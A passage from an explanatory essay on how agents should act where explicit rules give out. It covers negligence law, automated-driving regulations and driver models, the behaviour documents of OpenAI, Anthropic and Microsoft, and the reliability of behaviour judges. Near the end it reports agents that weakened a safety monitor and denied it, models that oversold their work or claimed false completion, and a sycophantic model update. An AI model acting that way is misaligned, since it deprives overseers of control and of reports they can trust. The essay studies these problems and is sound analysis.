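These are quick judgments by people working alone, and better conditions might produce better ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked their judge whether each clip was safe before asking which was better. This added about half a second to a seven-second comparison, and the car then spent less time on the grass than when it had learned from preferences alone, though it also covered less of the track. In the apple arena, agents trained on the hand-drawn curves ate two apples, while agents trained on the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" ate barely one. Neither experiment measured whether the judgments became more accurate, but both suggest that asking a better question is worth the extra effort.

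Collecting more judgments helps less. The apple agent's performance leveled off after about 250 curves. Experience doesn't necessarily correct mistakes. Feigh's players changed their decisions more after bad results than after good ones, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong.

Even careful review can backfire. In one of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' games, the agent flies a bird between pipes. Flying high is dangerous when the pipes are copper, but the agent can't tell which ones are. A simulated expert flew the course, and the software recorded every point where the agent would have acted differently. One version treated all these differences as blind spots, where the agent should ask for help. In another, the expert first reviewed the differences and cleared the harmless ones.

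| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward, strict expert | Reward, lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −319 | −316 |
| Expert flies, no review | −198 | −186 |
| Expert flies, then reviews the differences | −151 | −373 |
| Agent flies, expert corrects it | −147 | −125 |

The review helped when the expert was strict, but with the lenient expert the agent did worse than if it had never asked for help. That expert's verdicts were correct by its own standard, but they covered only the places an expert goes. The bird was still safe at the points the expert cleared, so the agent didn't ask for help there and went on to fly high past the copper pipes. With either expert, the agent did best when the expert watched the agent's own flight, presumably because the verdicts then covered the trouble this agent was likely to get into.

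Rahtz and colleagues hope *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, will help people judge behavior they can't assess unaided. In one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The researchers' experiments don't test any of these methods, and a debate about the corridor would still work only if one side mentioned the patient.

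On current evidence, the hospital would do best to show nurses clips of the robot's own runs rather than a porter's, stop each clip at the decision, include a record of any calls the robot has made, and ask whether the behavior is safe before asking whether it is good. An afternoon of reviewing clips this way would probably expose the robot that drives around patients, provided at least one clip includes a patient.

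## Can the standard of a competent person fill the gaps in explicit rules?

A hospital porter who finds a patient on the floor knows she should get help, even though her training didn't cover every situation she might meet and her job description probably mentions only beds, trolleys and samples. If she walked past, her manager wouldn't accept the excuse that nobody had told her to stop. Lawmakers rely on the same expectation of competence where they can't list every case, and regulators now apply it to driverless cars.

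### The reasonable person

Under the law of *negligence*, anyone who owes others a duty of care must be as careful as a reasonable person would be in the same circumstances. If they aren't, they must compensate anyone harmed as a result. In an 1837 English case, a man built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. After it did, he argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent person. In 1971 another English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

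An agent can meet the standard of a competent person without finding the best possible action, so the standard is a test of acceptable behavior. It also covers some failures to act, which are missed by impact penalties. In England, for example, a hospital owes its patients a duty of care, but a passing stranger generally has no legal duty to help someone lying in the street.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

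B < P · L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that stopping to call the ward desk costs the hospital a dollar in delay, and that a patient left alone has a 1 in 100 chance of coming to $50,000 worth of harm. P · L is then $500, so the robot should call. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has thought of the patient and estimated P and L.

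A robot has to estimate within seconds what a competent person would do. A court makes the same estimate after the event, with months to think and lawyers on both sides to tell it what matters. The court also knows how things turned out, so outcome bias can affect its judgment.

### A contract that doesn't mention vases

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every state of the world. Economists accept that people can almost never write such a contract, because they can't think of everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term about something nobody can verify. People also sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court fill it once more is known.

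Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. They suggest borrowing a result from economics, that an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks may do better to reward those tasks less strongly. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary, for example, so that they don't focus only on test scores. If the hospital cut its robot's penalty from 1 point per second to 0.1, driving round the patient would earn 93.5 points, and calling for help and then driving on would earn 91.5. The robot would still drive round, but the gap would be 2 points instead of 20, so a much smaller reward for helping could close it.

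Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because contracts also have *implied terms* that fill such gaps. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. She also knows that some obligations would be unreasonable, such as finishing the job after her employer has locked her out.

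Whether "avoid the vase" is an implied term depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind if the robot breaks the vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that anyone could write a community's norms into a robot. They want a robot that can predict which actions its community would consider wrong and penalize those actions when deciding what to do. People do this partly through guilt and shame, and children understand before age three that rules depend on context.

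The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but later developments have supported part of it. Language models have since learned a great deal from human writing about what people disapprove of, so predicting disapproval is probably no longer the harder half of the problem. However, an agent can predict disapproval accurately and still go ahead. A prediction also won't help much where the community has no settled view. For example, hospital staff may all agree that the robot should call the ward desk but disagree about whether it should then wait.

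### The competent and careful driver

Driving regulators have gone furthest in applying the standard of a competent person to machines. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two parallel regulations for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. As Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), UN Regulations bind countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, including Japan and European Union members. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide how much of it to write into law.

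The central principle in both is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to show this in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument backed by evidence. In a safety case for the hospital robot, the hospital might claim that the robot never leaves a patient on the floor without help. It would argue that the robot recognizes when someone is lying down and calls the desk, and would offer 2,000 test runs with volunteers as evidence. An auditor could then ask how many of the volunteers were under a blanket, since the robot might not recognize a person who is covered.

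Manufacturers must still test their cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. But the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum in March that the regulations rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This makes sense for unforeseen situations, because no one can write tests for them in advance. It also gives the manufacturer a lot of say in what counts as competent. Proposed guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver, a direct description of good behavior, or both, with no presumption that either approach is better.

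Regulators expect to learn from experience, and a working group has until January 2029 to submit final drafts of further amendments. In contract terms, this is planned renegotiation. The framework assumes, however, that the cars' software doesn't change its driving behavior by learning on the road, so a car in an unfamiliar situation has to rely on what it learned before release.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark but adds one for the roads as a whole. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A car could meet the first aim but work against the second, for instance by drawing passengers away from trains. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must also meet an "acceptably safe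 standard" and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably" largely to the principles and to the officials who apply them.

### Calculating what a driver could have done

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway, shows what it takes to turn this standard into a test oracle. Its explicit rule for *cut-ins*, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For conditions the rules don't specify, the regulation's text, as published on the legal research site Lexploria, requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

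An annex, reproduced on the car-industry site MarkLines, offers two mathematical models of that driver. If the model driver would have avoided a collision in simulation, the collision was preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. Eniser and colleagues didn't know which failures were avoidable, so they used easier versions of a situation. The driver models instead estimate what a person could have avoided.

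In the first model, the simulated driver notices another car once it strays more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Deceleration rises to about 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

The second model reacts as soon as the two cars' paths seem likely to cross and the gap looks too short. It also needs 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes at up to 4 m/s², the annex's limit for comfortable braking, or at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

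Suppose the automated car is traveling at 25 m/s (56 mph). A car in the next lane, 24 meters ahead and 1.7 meters to the side, is traveling at 15 m/s, so the automated car closes the gap by 10 meters every second. The slower car starts moving sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in | 0.375 s | At once |
| Starts braking | 1.525 s | 0.75 s |
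| Gap when braking starts | 8.75 m | 16.5 m |
| Gap it needs to match speeds | 9.5 m | 14.1 m |
| Result | Collision | No collision |

The first model needs a gap of about 9.4 meters to avoid a collision. It closes 5.5 meters while braking builds up and another 7.72²/(2 × 7.6), or 3.9 meters, at full braking. The actual gap is shorter, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 3 m/s. The second model avoids the collision even if it never brakes harder than 4 m/s².

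So if an automated car crashed in this cut-in, it would be excused under the first model but not under the second. The annex says only that assessors can take guidance from the two models. The phrase "competent and careful human driver" applies to anything that can happen on a road, but making the standard computable has meant listing cases again, and the models cover three: a car cutting in, a car pulling out to reveal something slower ahead, and a car braking suddenly.

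### How real drivers compare

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked both models against real people. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars. In each one, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had avoided a collision by braking. They reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the driver's braking and let each model drive instead.

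| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake | 4 | 0 |
| Typical (median) difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the first model failed in 3 of the 24 events where braking was needed. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. People tend to react faster when a danger develops faster, but this model's reaction time is fixed. The second model was too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the person did, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

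*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey of driver models, distinguishes being careful (noticing risks in time) from being competent (handling the car well). Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model seems to be neither careful nor competent and that the second may be too careful. If used as an oracle, the first would miss failures by passing cars that have crashes people avoid, while the second could raise false alarms by failing cars for crashes that no careful person could have prevented.

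The comparison is slightly unfair to the first model because a sample of near-crashes leaves out anyone who reacted half a second later and crashed. The sample also excludes distracted drivers, though that seems right for a standard of care. But two thirds of the drivers were under 35 and perhaps less experienced than average, and they still avoided three crashes that the model didn't. Olleja and colleagues want future models tested on crashes as well as near-crashes.

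Waymo's model of an attentive, unimpaired driver already varies its reaction time. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time follows a straight line fitted to drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = c + k · (ramp-up time).

The ramp-up time reflects how gradually the conflict develops. With invented values of c = 0.3 seconds and k = 0.6, the model responds in 0.6 seconds to a danger that develops in half a second, and in 1.5 seconds to one that develops in two seconds. Lowering *c* makes every response faster, like choosing a quicker driver from the population. Waymo can therefore choose how strict the test is, and measuring human drivers can't determine how quick a competent driver has to be.

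Better models of people are still imperfect. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes one that simulates how a driver's expectations change. When a vehicle intrudes from the side, the model still brakes slightly earlier and steers slightly later than real drivers. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues also point out in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that avoiding collisions is only part of driving well. For example, a car that never hits anything can still block an ambulance.

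### When nobody has been in the agent's position

The competent-person standard suits driving because so many people drive and researchers can film them. But a person drives only one car at a time, so there is no human example of driving a whole fleet through dark intersections, as Waymo's software did during the San Francisco power cut.

One reply is to compare the agent with a person in the most similar job, perhaps a traffic controller in Waymo's case. Courts often reason by analogy in this way, but the choice of analogy can decide the case. A nurse who finds a patient on the floor should check their breathing, while a visitor need only fetch someone. The hospital robot matches neither, because it has no hands but can call the ward desk faster than either of them.

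The law treats blindness as part of the circumstances, so a blind pedestrian has to take the care that a reasonable blind person would. The hospital could likewise ask what a sensible porter would do if she had no hands but had a direct line to the desk. Most of its staff could probably answer that, but they would have more trouble imagining what she would do if she were in eight corridors at once.

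Superhuman abilities cause the opposite problem, because they can make a human benchmark too lenient. In the cut-in above, an automated car that started braking after 0.2 seconds would have 22 meters left and could slow down comfortably. If it crashed anyway, the collision would still count as unpreventable under the first model.

The regulations partly allow for this. The new ones require a car to be "at least" as safe as a careful driver, and under the annex to Regulation No. 157, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that people couldn't. British law on careless driving goes a little further. In judging what a competent and careful driver would have done, a court must consider what the accused knew as well as what they should have known. If a court applied that rule to a car whose sensors had detected a pedestrian, as the Cruise car's had, the maker couldn't argue that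 a person would have missed the pedestrian.

Another reply is to judge machines against other machines, much as courts judge surgeons against other surgeons. The standard would then rise as the technology improved, but machines that shared a fault would all meet it.

None of these replies covers a choice that arises only because of the new ability. A robot with a heat camera might notice that a visitor walking past has a high fever. No porter could have noticed this, so the robot has no practice to copy when deciding whether to stop the visitor and tell them, or whether to alert the ward they are about to enter.

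## What do AI developers' behavior documents tell agents to do in unforeseen cases?

Regulators can ask what a careful driver would do because driving is one job. A general-purpose language-model agent may book a flight and then edit a patient database, so no single profession's standard covers its work, and its developer has to write one. Documents that set such standards are often called *model specs*. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun publishing them with little independent guidance on how to do it.

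For cases nobody foresaw, OpenAI relies mostly on ranked rules and agreed limits, Anthropic on the model's judgment, and Microsoft on keeping people in control even if the task fails.

### OpenAI's limits on what an agent may do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. *Root* rules come from the document, and nobody can override them. *System* rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, rank next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds an application and then instructions from the user. *Guidelines* rank last, and the model can drop them if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else.

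The October 2025 version of OpenAI's behavior document (OpenAI, 2025) required an agent to work within a *scope of autonomy* that it and the user both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants the agent to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent asks the user to confirm its assumptions, which include nonstop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish.

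The agent may not leave the agreed scope, even for something that seems to be in the user's best interest. If it needs a wider scope, it has to ask. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same scope. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything.

Within the scope, the agent had to keep side effects small and tell the user about them. OpenAI listed examples of side effects, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, rather than giving a formula as the researchers who designed impact penalties did. It told the model to prefer actions that the model could easily reverse itself. Before an irreversible step, the agent might make a backup, try a dry run or write down what it has done, in case the plan fails or someone shuts it down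 halfway.

When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize the irreversible costs it expects from a misunderstanding. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that a user wants an old folder deleted, and that deleting it wrongly would cost the user eight hours of work. The expected cost of going ahead is 5 percent of 480 minutes, or 24 minutes. A question that takes the user one minute to answer is clearly worth asking. (The numbers are invented, and an agent would rarely know them.)

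If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. This makes sense for most root rules because they are prohibitions, and an agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. It makes less sense if something bad will happen unless the agent acts.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on October 29, 2026. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

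OpenAI's revised Model Spec keeps the basic hierarchy, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the AI model he consulted responded that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also added a warning against getting around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly.

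One rule that stayed at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when it sees signs that it is in a simulation or a test. Without that rule, an agent that deletes files freely because it suspects a test might seem reckless when it is only guessing that the deletions aren't real. If an agent instead behaved well because it suspected a test, its developers would learn nothing about how it behaves in ordinary use.

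### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In the version of *Claude's Constitution* published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in its Claude models over imposing strict rules, and that it tries to give reasons for the rules it does impose.

Anthropic acknowledges that rules make behavior more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, make a model harder to manipulate, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, but judgment can adapt to situations that no rule anticipated. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

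It also describes a risk of training models on narrow rules. If a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the person, the model may learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. That could then affect its behavior in many cases the rule doesn't cover.

Claude can ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its circumstances differ from a person's. This test is close to the legal standard of a competent person, and both are weaker when nobody has been in the agent's position.

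The constitution favors judgment, but it restricts drastic action and sets a strong default toward conventional, expected behavior. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for authorization or decline, rather than act unilaterally. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices reversible and continuing with other work. It should take special care before anything destructive, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

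Anthropic also sets a few *hard constraints*, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so it can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. OpenAI's default to inaction follows the same reasoning. Anthropic adds that refusing isn't automatically safe in other respects.

### Microsoft's rule about failing

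Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Microsoft's rule about failing addresses a weakness of agents trained by reward. If training rewards only finished tasks, an agent blocked by a restriction has a reason to look for a way around it. Under Microsoft's rule, "I couldn't do this without permission to open that folder" is an acceptable result. Anthropic has a similar but softer rule. Claude may report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a safeguard.

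But the rule applies only where someone has already written a relevant restriction, so it doesn't help an agent with a harmful action that no rule forbids. The draft also had no effect on any model when it came out, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Microsoft planned to revise it and use the revised version to guide development from 2027.

### Forty emails and a midnight deletion

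Suppose a hospital administrator asks an agent to clean up her inbox by deleting whatever she no longer needs, then boards a long flight. The agent finds 40 emails about a patient who fell in a corridor almost seven years ago, some from the patient's lawyer. The agent can't tell whether the claim was settled. The hospital's mail system deletes messages after seven years unless they are in a folder called "Legal", and it will delete these 40 at midnight.

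| Document | Delete the emails now? | Move them to "Legal" if she can't be reached? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025 text) | No, ask first | Yes if filing is within the agreed scope, otherwise no |
| *Claude's Constitution* | No, ask first | Probably, and tell her |
| Microsoft's draft | Probably not, ask first | No, if the deletion schedule counts as a rule |

The middle column is easy because the administrator probably wasn't thinking of legal records, and she can't recover them once they're deleted. OpenAI gives a very similar example, in which a user wants newsletters canceled and old promotional emails deleted. The approved response offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Here, the agent can message the administrator about the 40 emails and continue with the rest. Microsoft's answer is less direct,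 but an agent that puts human control above finishing the task can leave the 40 emails in the inbox.

The midnight case is harder because the records will also be destroyed if the agent does nothing. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, what the agent should do depends on the scope it agreed with the user. If that scope included sorting messages into folders, moving these 40 is a small step that the agent can undo in seconds. If it covered only deletion, the agent must ask for a wider scope, and nobody will answer until the plane lands.

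The administrator never specified a scope. "Clean up" ordinarily includes filing things, so an agent could reasonably read the request as permission to save the emails. If it doesn't, its duty to follow the intent behind an instruction still favors saving them, but its duty to stay in scope forbids it. Both were root-level principles in 2025. If they really conflict, the agent should default to inaction, and the mail system deletes the evidence at midnight. A rule meant to prevent harm would then have allowed an irreversible loss to avoid a trivial, reversible change. I doubt many people at OpenAI would want that result, but a strict reading of the text can lead to it.

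Anthropic's text more clearly supports moving the emails. A good human assistant would probably put them somewhere safe and leave a note, and Claude should prefer reversible choices when it can't get an answer. But the seven-year schedule may exist for a reason, such as a privacy law that limits how long a hospital may keep patient information, and Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Two runs of the same model could weigh these points differently, and a tester would struggle to call either run a violation.

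Under Microsoft's document, moving the emails to an exempt folder looks like a workaround if the deletion schedule is one of the rules. But the rule about failing doesn't resolve this case, because the agent can finish the clean-up without cheating and still lose the evidence.

Now suppose the administrator lands before midnight and replies, "Delete them all." Her intent is now clear, but destroying records needed for a lawsuit is illegal in many places. OpenAI's requirement to obey the law was a system-level rule, so she couldn't override it. The agent could decline, but it couldn't alert the patient's lawyer, because OpenAI barred its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. Anthropic also basically rules out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Neither company specifies how sure the agent must be that the legal claim is still active before it refuses, and this agent knows only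 that a lawyer wrote to the hospital seven years ago.

### Rules or judgment

The best argument for rules is that other people can check whether an agent followed them. A tester can read the record of a run and see whether the agent asked before deleting anything, without having to judge whether the agent was wise. Rules also let users predict what an agent will do with their files. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that a model could in theory work out many of its default behaviors from higher-level principles, but considered this impractical to do on the fly and worse for predictability.

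Rules also limit the damage if the model's values are wrong. The 2025 *Model Spec* let the model consider OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting its instructions, but not act directly on that goal unless someone told it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a chain of command rather than letting models act on their own view of what is good. An agent with a mistaken view of what is good can do a lot of harm while trying to help, and its developer may not discover the mistake beforehand.

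The best argument for judgment is that people write rules with certain situations in mind, and an agent that applies a rule in a situation they didn't foresee may defeat its purpose, as with the 40 emails. Adding more rules creates more chances for them to conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that force a model to trade off one principle in a spec against another, and found thousands of cases of direct contradiction or ambiguity.

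Examples can help a model interpret a rule only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 *Model Spec* have answers that several principles support, so they don't teach the model what to do when principles conflict. The older email example has the same limitation. Nearly everyone would agree with archiving the promotional emails, and no complication, such as a midnight deadline, makes the choice harder.

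Each company combines rules with judgment. Anthropic has its hard constraints, and OpenAI now asks for good judgment in unfamiliar situations. They still disagree about who should decide what to do when instructions don't cover a situation. In the 2026 text, OpenAI warns that a model that reads instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. It wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. That works well when the user is available. With the administrator on a plane, the agent has to act on a prediction of what she would want or let the deadline pass.

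The choice between fixed rules and judgment therefore depends on how good the model's judgment is, and on whether anyone can verify this before relying on it. A hospital might reasonably let an agent use its judgment when moving emails between folders but require it to follow a fixed rule when deleting them.

### Do the models comply?

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to close the gap. Anthropic says that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

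OpenAI measures compliance with its *Model Spec* by giving a model a prompt and having another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the response. The grader's instructions include the *Model Spec*, and each prompt has its own grading criteria. To check the criteria, the researchers wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them compliant or not, and compared the labels with the grades. When a label and a grade differed, they reviewed the case by hand to find out whether the criteria, the grader or the label was wrong.

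The evaluation excludes agentic settings, where the model uses tools and changes things. It can therefore test whether a model writes that it will show the administrator a list before deleting anything, but not whether the model then waits for her answer.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behavior, using the developers' own models as judges. It found that compliance differed by up to 20 percent between developers. It also cites an update released in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the *Model Spec* prohibited.

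Research on agents is less reassuring. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, gave nine models 90 computer tasks designed to lead them to pursue a goal that was unsafe, contradictory or unsuitable in context. On average, the agents showed this tendency in about 81 percent of cases. The tasks were deliberately difficult and the models are now old, so the figure doesn't measure how often current agents make everyday mistakes, such as deleting the wrong email. But it does show that models can act much less sensibly than they answer questions.

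More capable models have subtler problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement. If it is typical, it weakens the case for rules as well as the case for judgment, because a rule requiring agents to report side effects is of little use if their reports are unreliable.

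In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

On any ordinary reading of the 2025 *Model Spec*, a routine instruction doesn't extend an agent's scope to the systems that monitor it. This rule was already in writing, and the agents needed no special insight to recognize it. The hospital would be safer giving the agent an account that can move messages in the administrator's inbox but can't delete them.

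## How often do judges of agent behavior disagree, and about what?

To check whether an agent follows a behavior document, a developer needs a person or model to judge what the agent did. OpenAI uses one of its own models. A second judge of either kind would often disagree, and several recent studies have measured how often.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high for a bad reason. Suppose two nurses each watch 100 clips of the hospital robot and accept or reject every one. They do this for a robot that fails about half the time, then for one that rarely fails. The counts are invented:

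| | Failures common | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first nurse rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second nurse rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The nurses agree on 90 clips both times. But with the second robot, each nurse rejects five clips and they never reject the same one. *Cohen's kappa* exposes this by asking how much better the judges do than chance:

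κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. In the second column each nurse accepts 95 percent of clips, so pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used with more than two judges.

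Safety tests often resemble the second column, because most of what an agent does is fine. Kappa then depends on a few disputed cases and can be low even when judges agree on most of the others, so some researchers also report *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently. The two measures differed widely in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where experts judged whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct. The experts agreed on 84.7 percent of the comments, which gave a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. But AC1 can be high even when judges never agree on a failure. For the nurses in the second column, who never did, it would be 0.89. Reporting all four counts lets readers see how often judges agreed on failures.

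### Three model judges and one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, went looking for requests that a behavior document handles badly. They built them in three steps:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Language models wrote a request for each pair that forces a choice between the two values, plus versions in which the user already leans one way. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
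3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. A model then rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The spread of those ratings (their standard deviation) measured how much the twelve disagreed.

Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantially different behavior across most of the models.

The researchers then asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the whole document, the request and the answer. Across 5,000 answers, Claude and o3 agreed 68 percent of the time, Claude and Gemini 72 percent, and o3 and Gemini 77 percent. Claude flagged 48 percent of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two flagged about 36 percent each. If the judges had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would have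 agreed 51 to 54 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

This matters most when someone turns the verdicts into a headline figure. Zhang and colleagues were especially interested in requests where all five OpenAI models failed, since that may mean the document itself is at fault. Among the requests on which the five models' answers differed most, all five failed in 9.7 percent of cases by majority vote. If one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the figure was 49.4 percent. (These requests were deliberately hard, the models are now old, and the judges were reading written answers rather than watching an agent act.)

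In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model supplied a detailed outline without either topic. The o3 judge passed it because nothing in the outline was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both judges were applying the requirement to be factual, but o3 took it to forbid only falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet took it to forbid misleading omissions as well.

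### Judges who are always stricter

Some disagreement arises only because some judges are stricter than others. *SpecEval* compared three model judges across the specifications of three developers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient for nearly every model it judged, and GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest. When judging by its own developer's rules, each of these two also scored its own answers slightly higher than the other judges did. Nearly all the scores were within 5 percentage points of the judges' average, though two judges could differ by more than 9 points on the same model.

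In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, GPT-5.4 systematically rejected runs that people accepted, while the four human graders showed no clear tendency to be strict or lenient.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the strictest judge changed from case to case, so the correction a tester can make for a consistently strict judge wouldn't have helped much. Claude flagged the most answers overall, but it passed an educational example of how banks assess loans, while o3 failed the same example because it had no disclaimer about financial advice.

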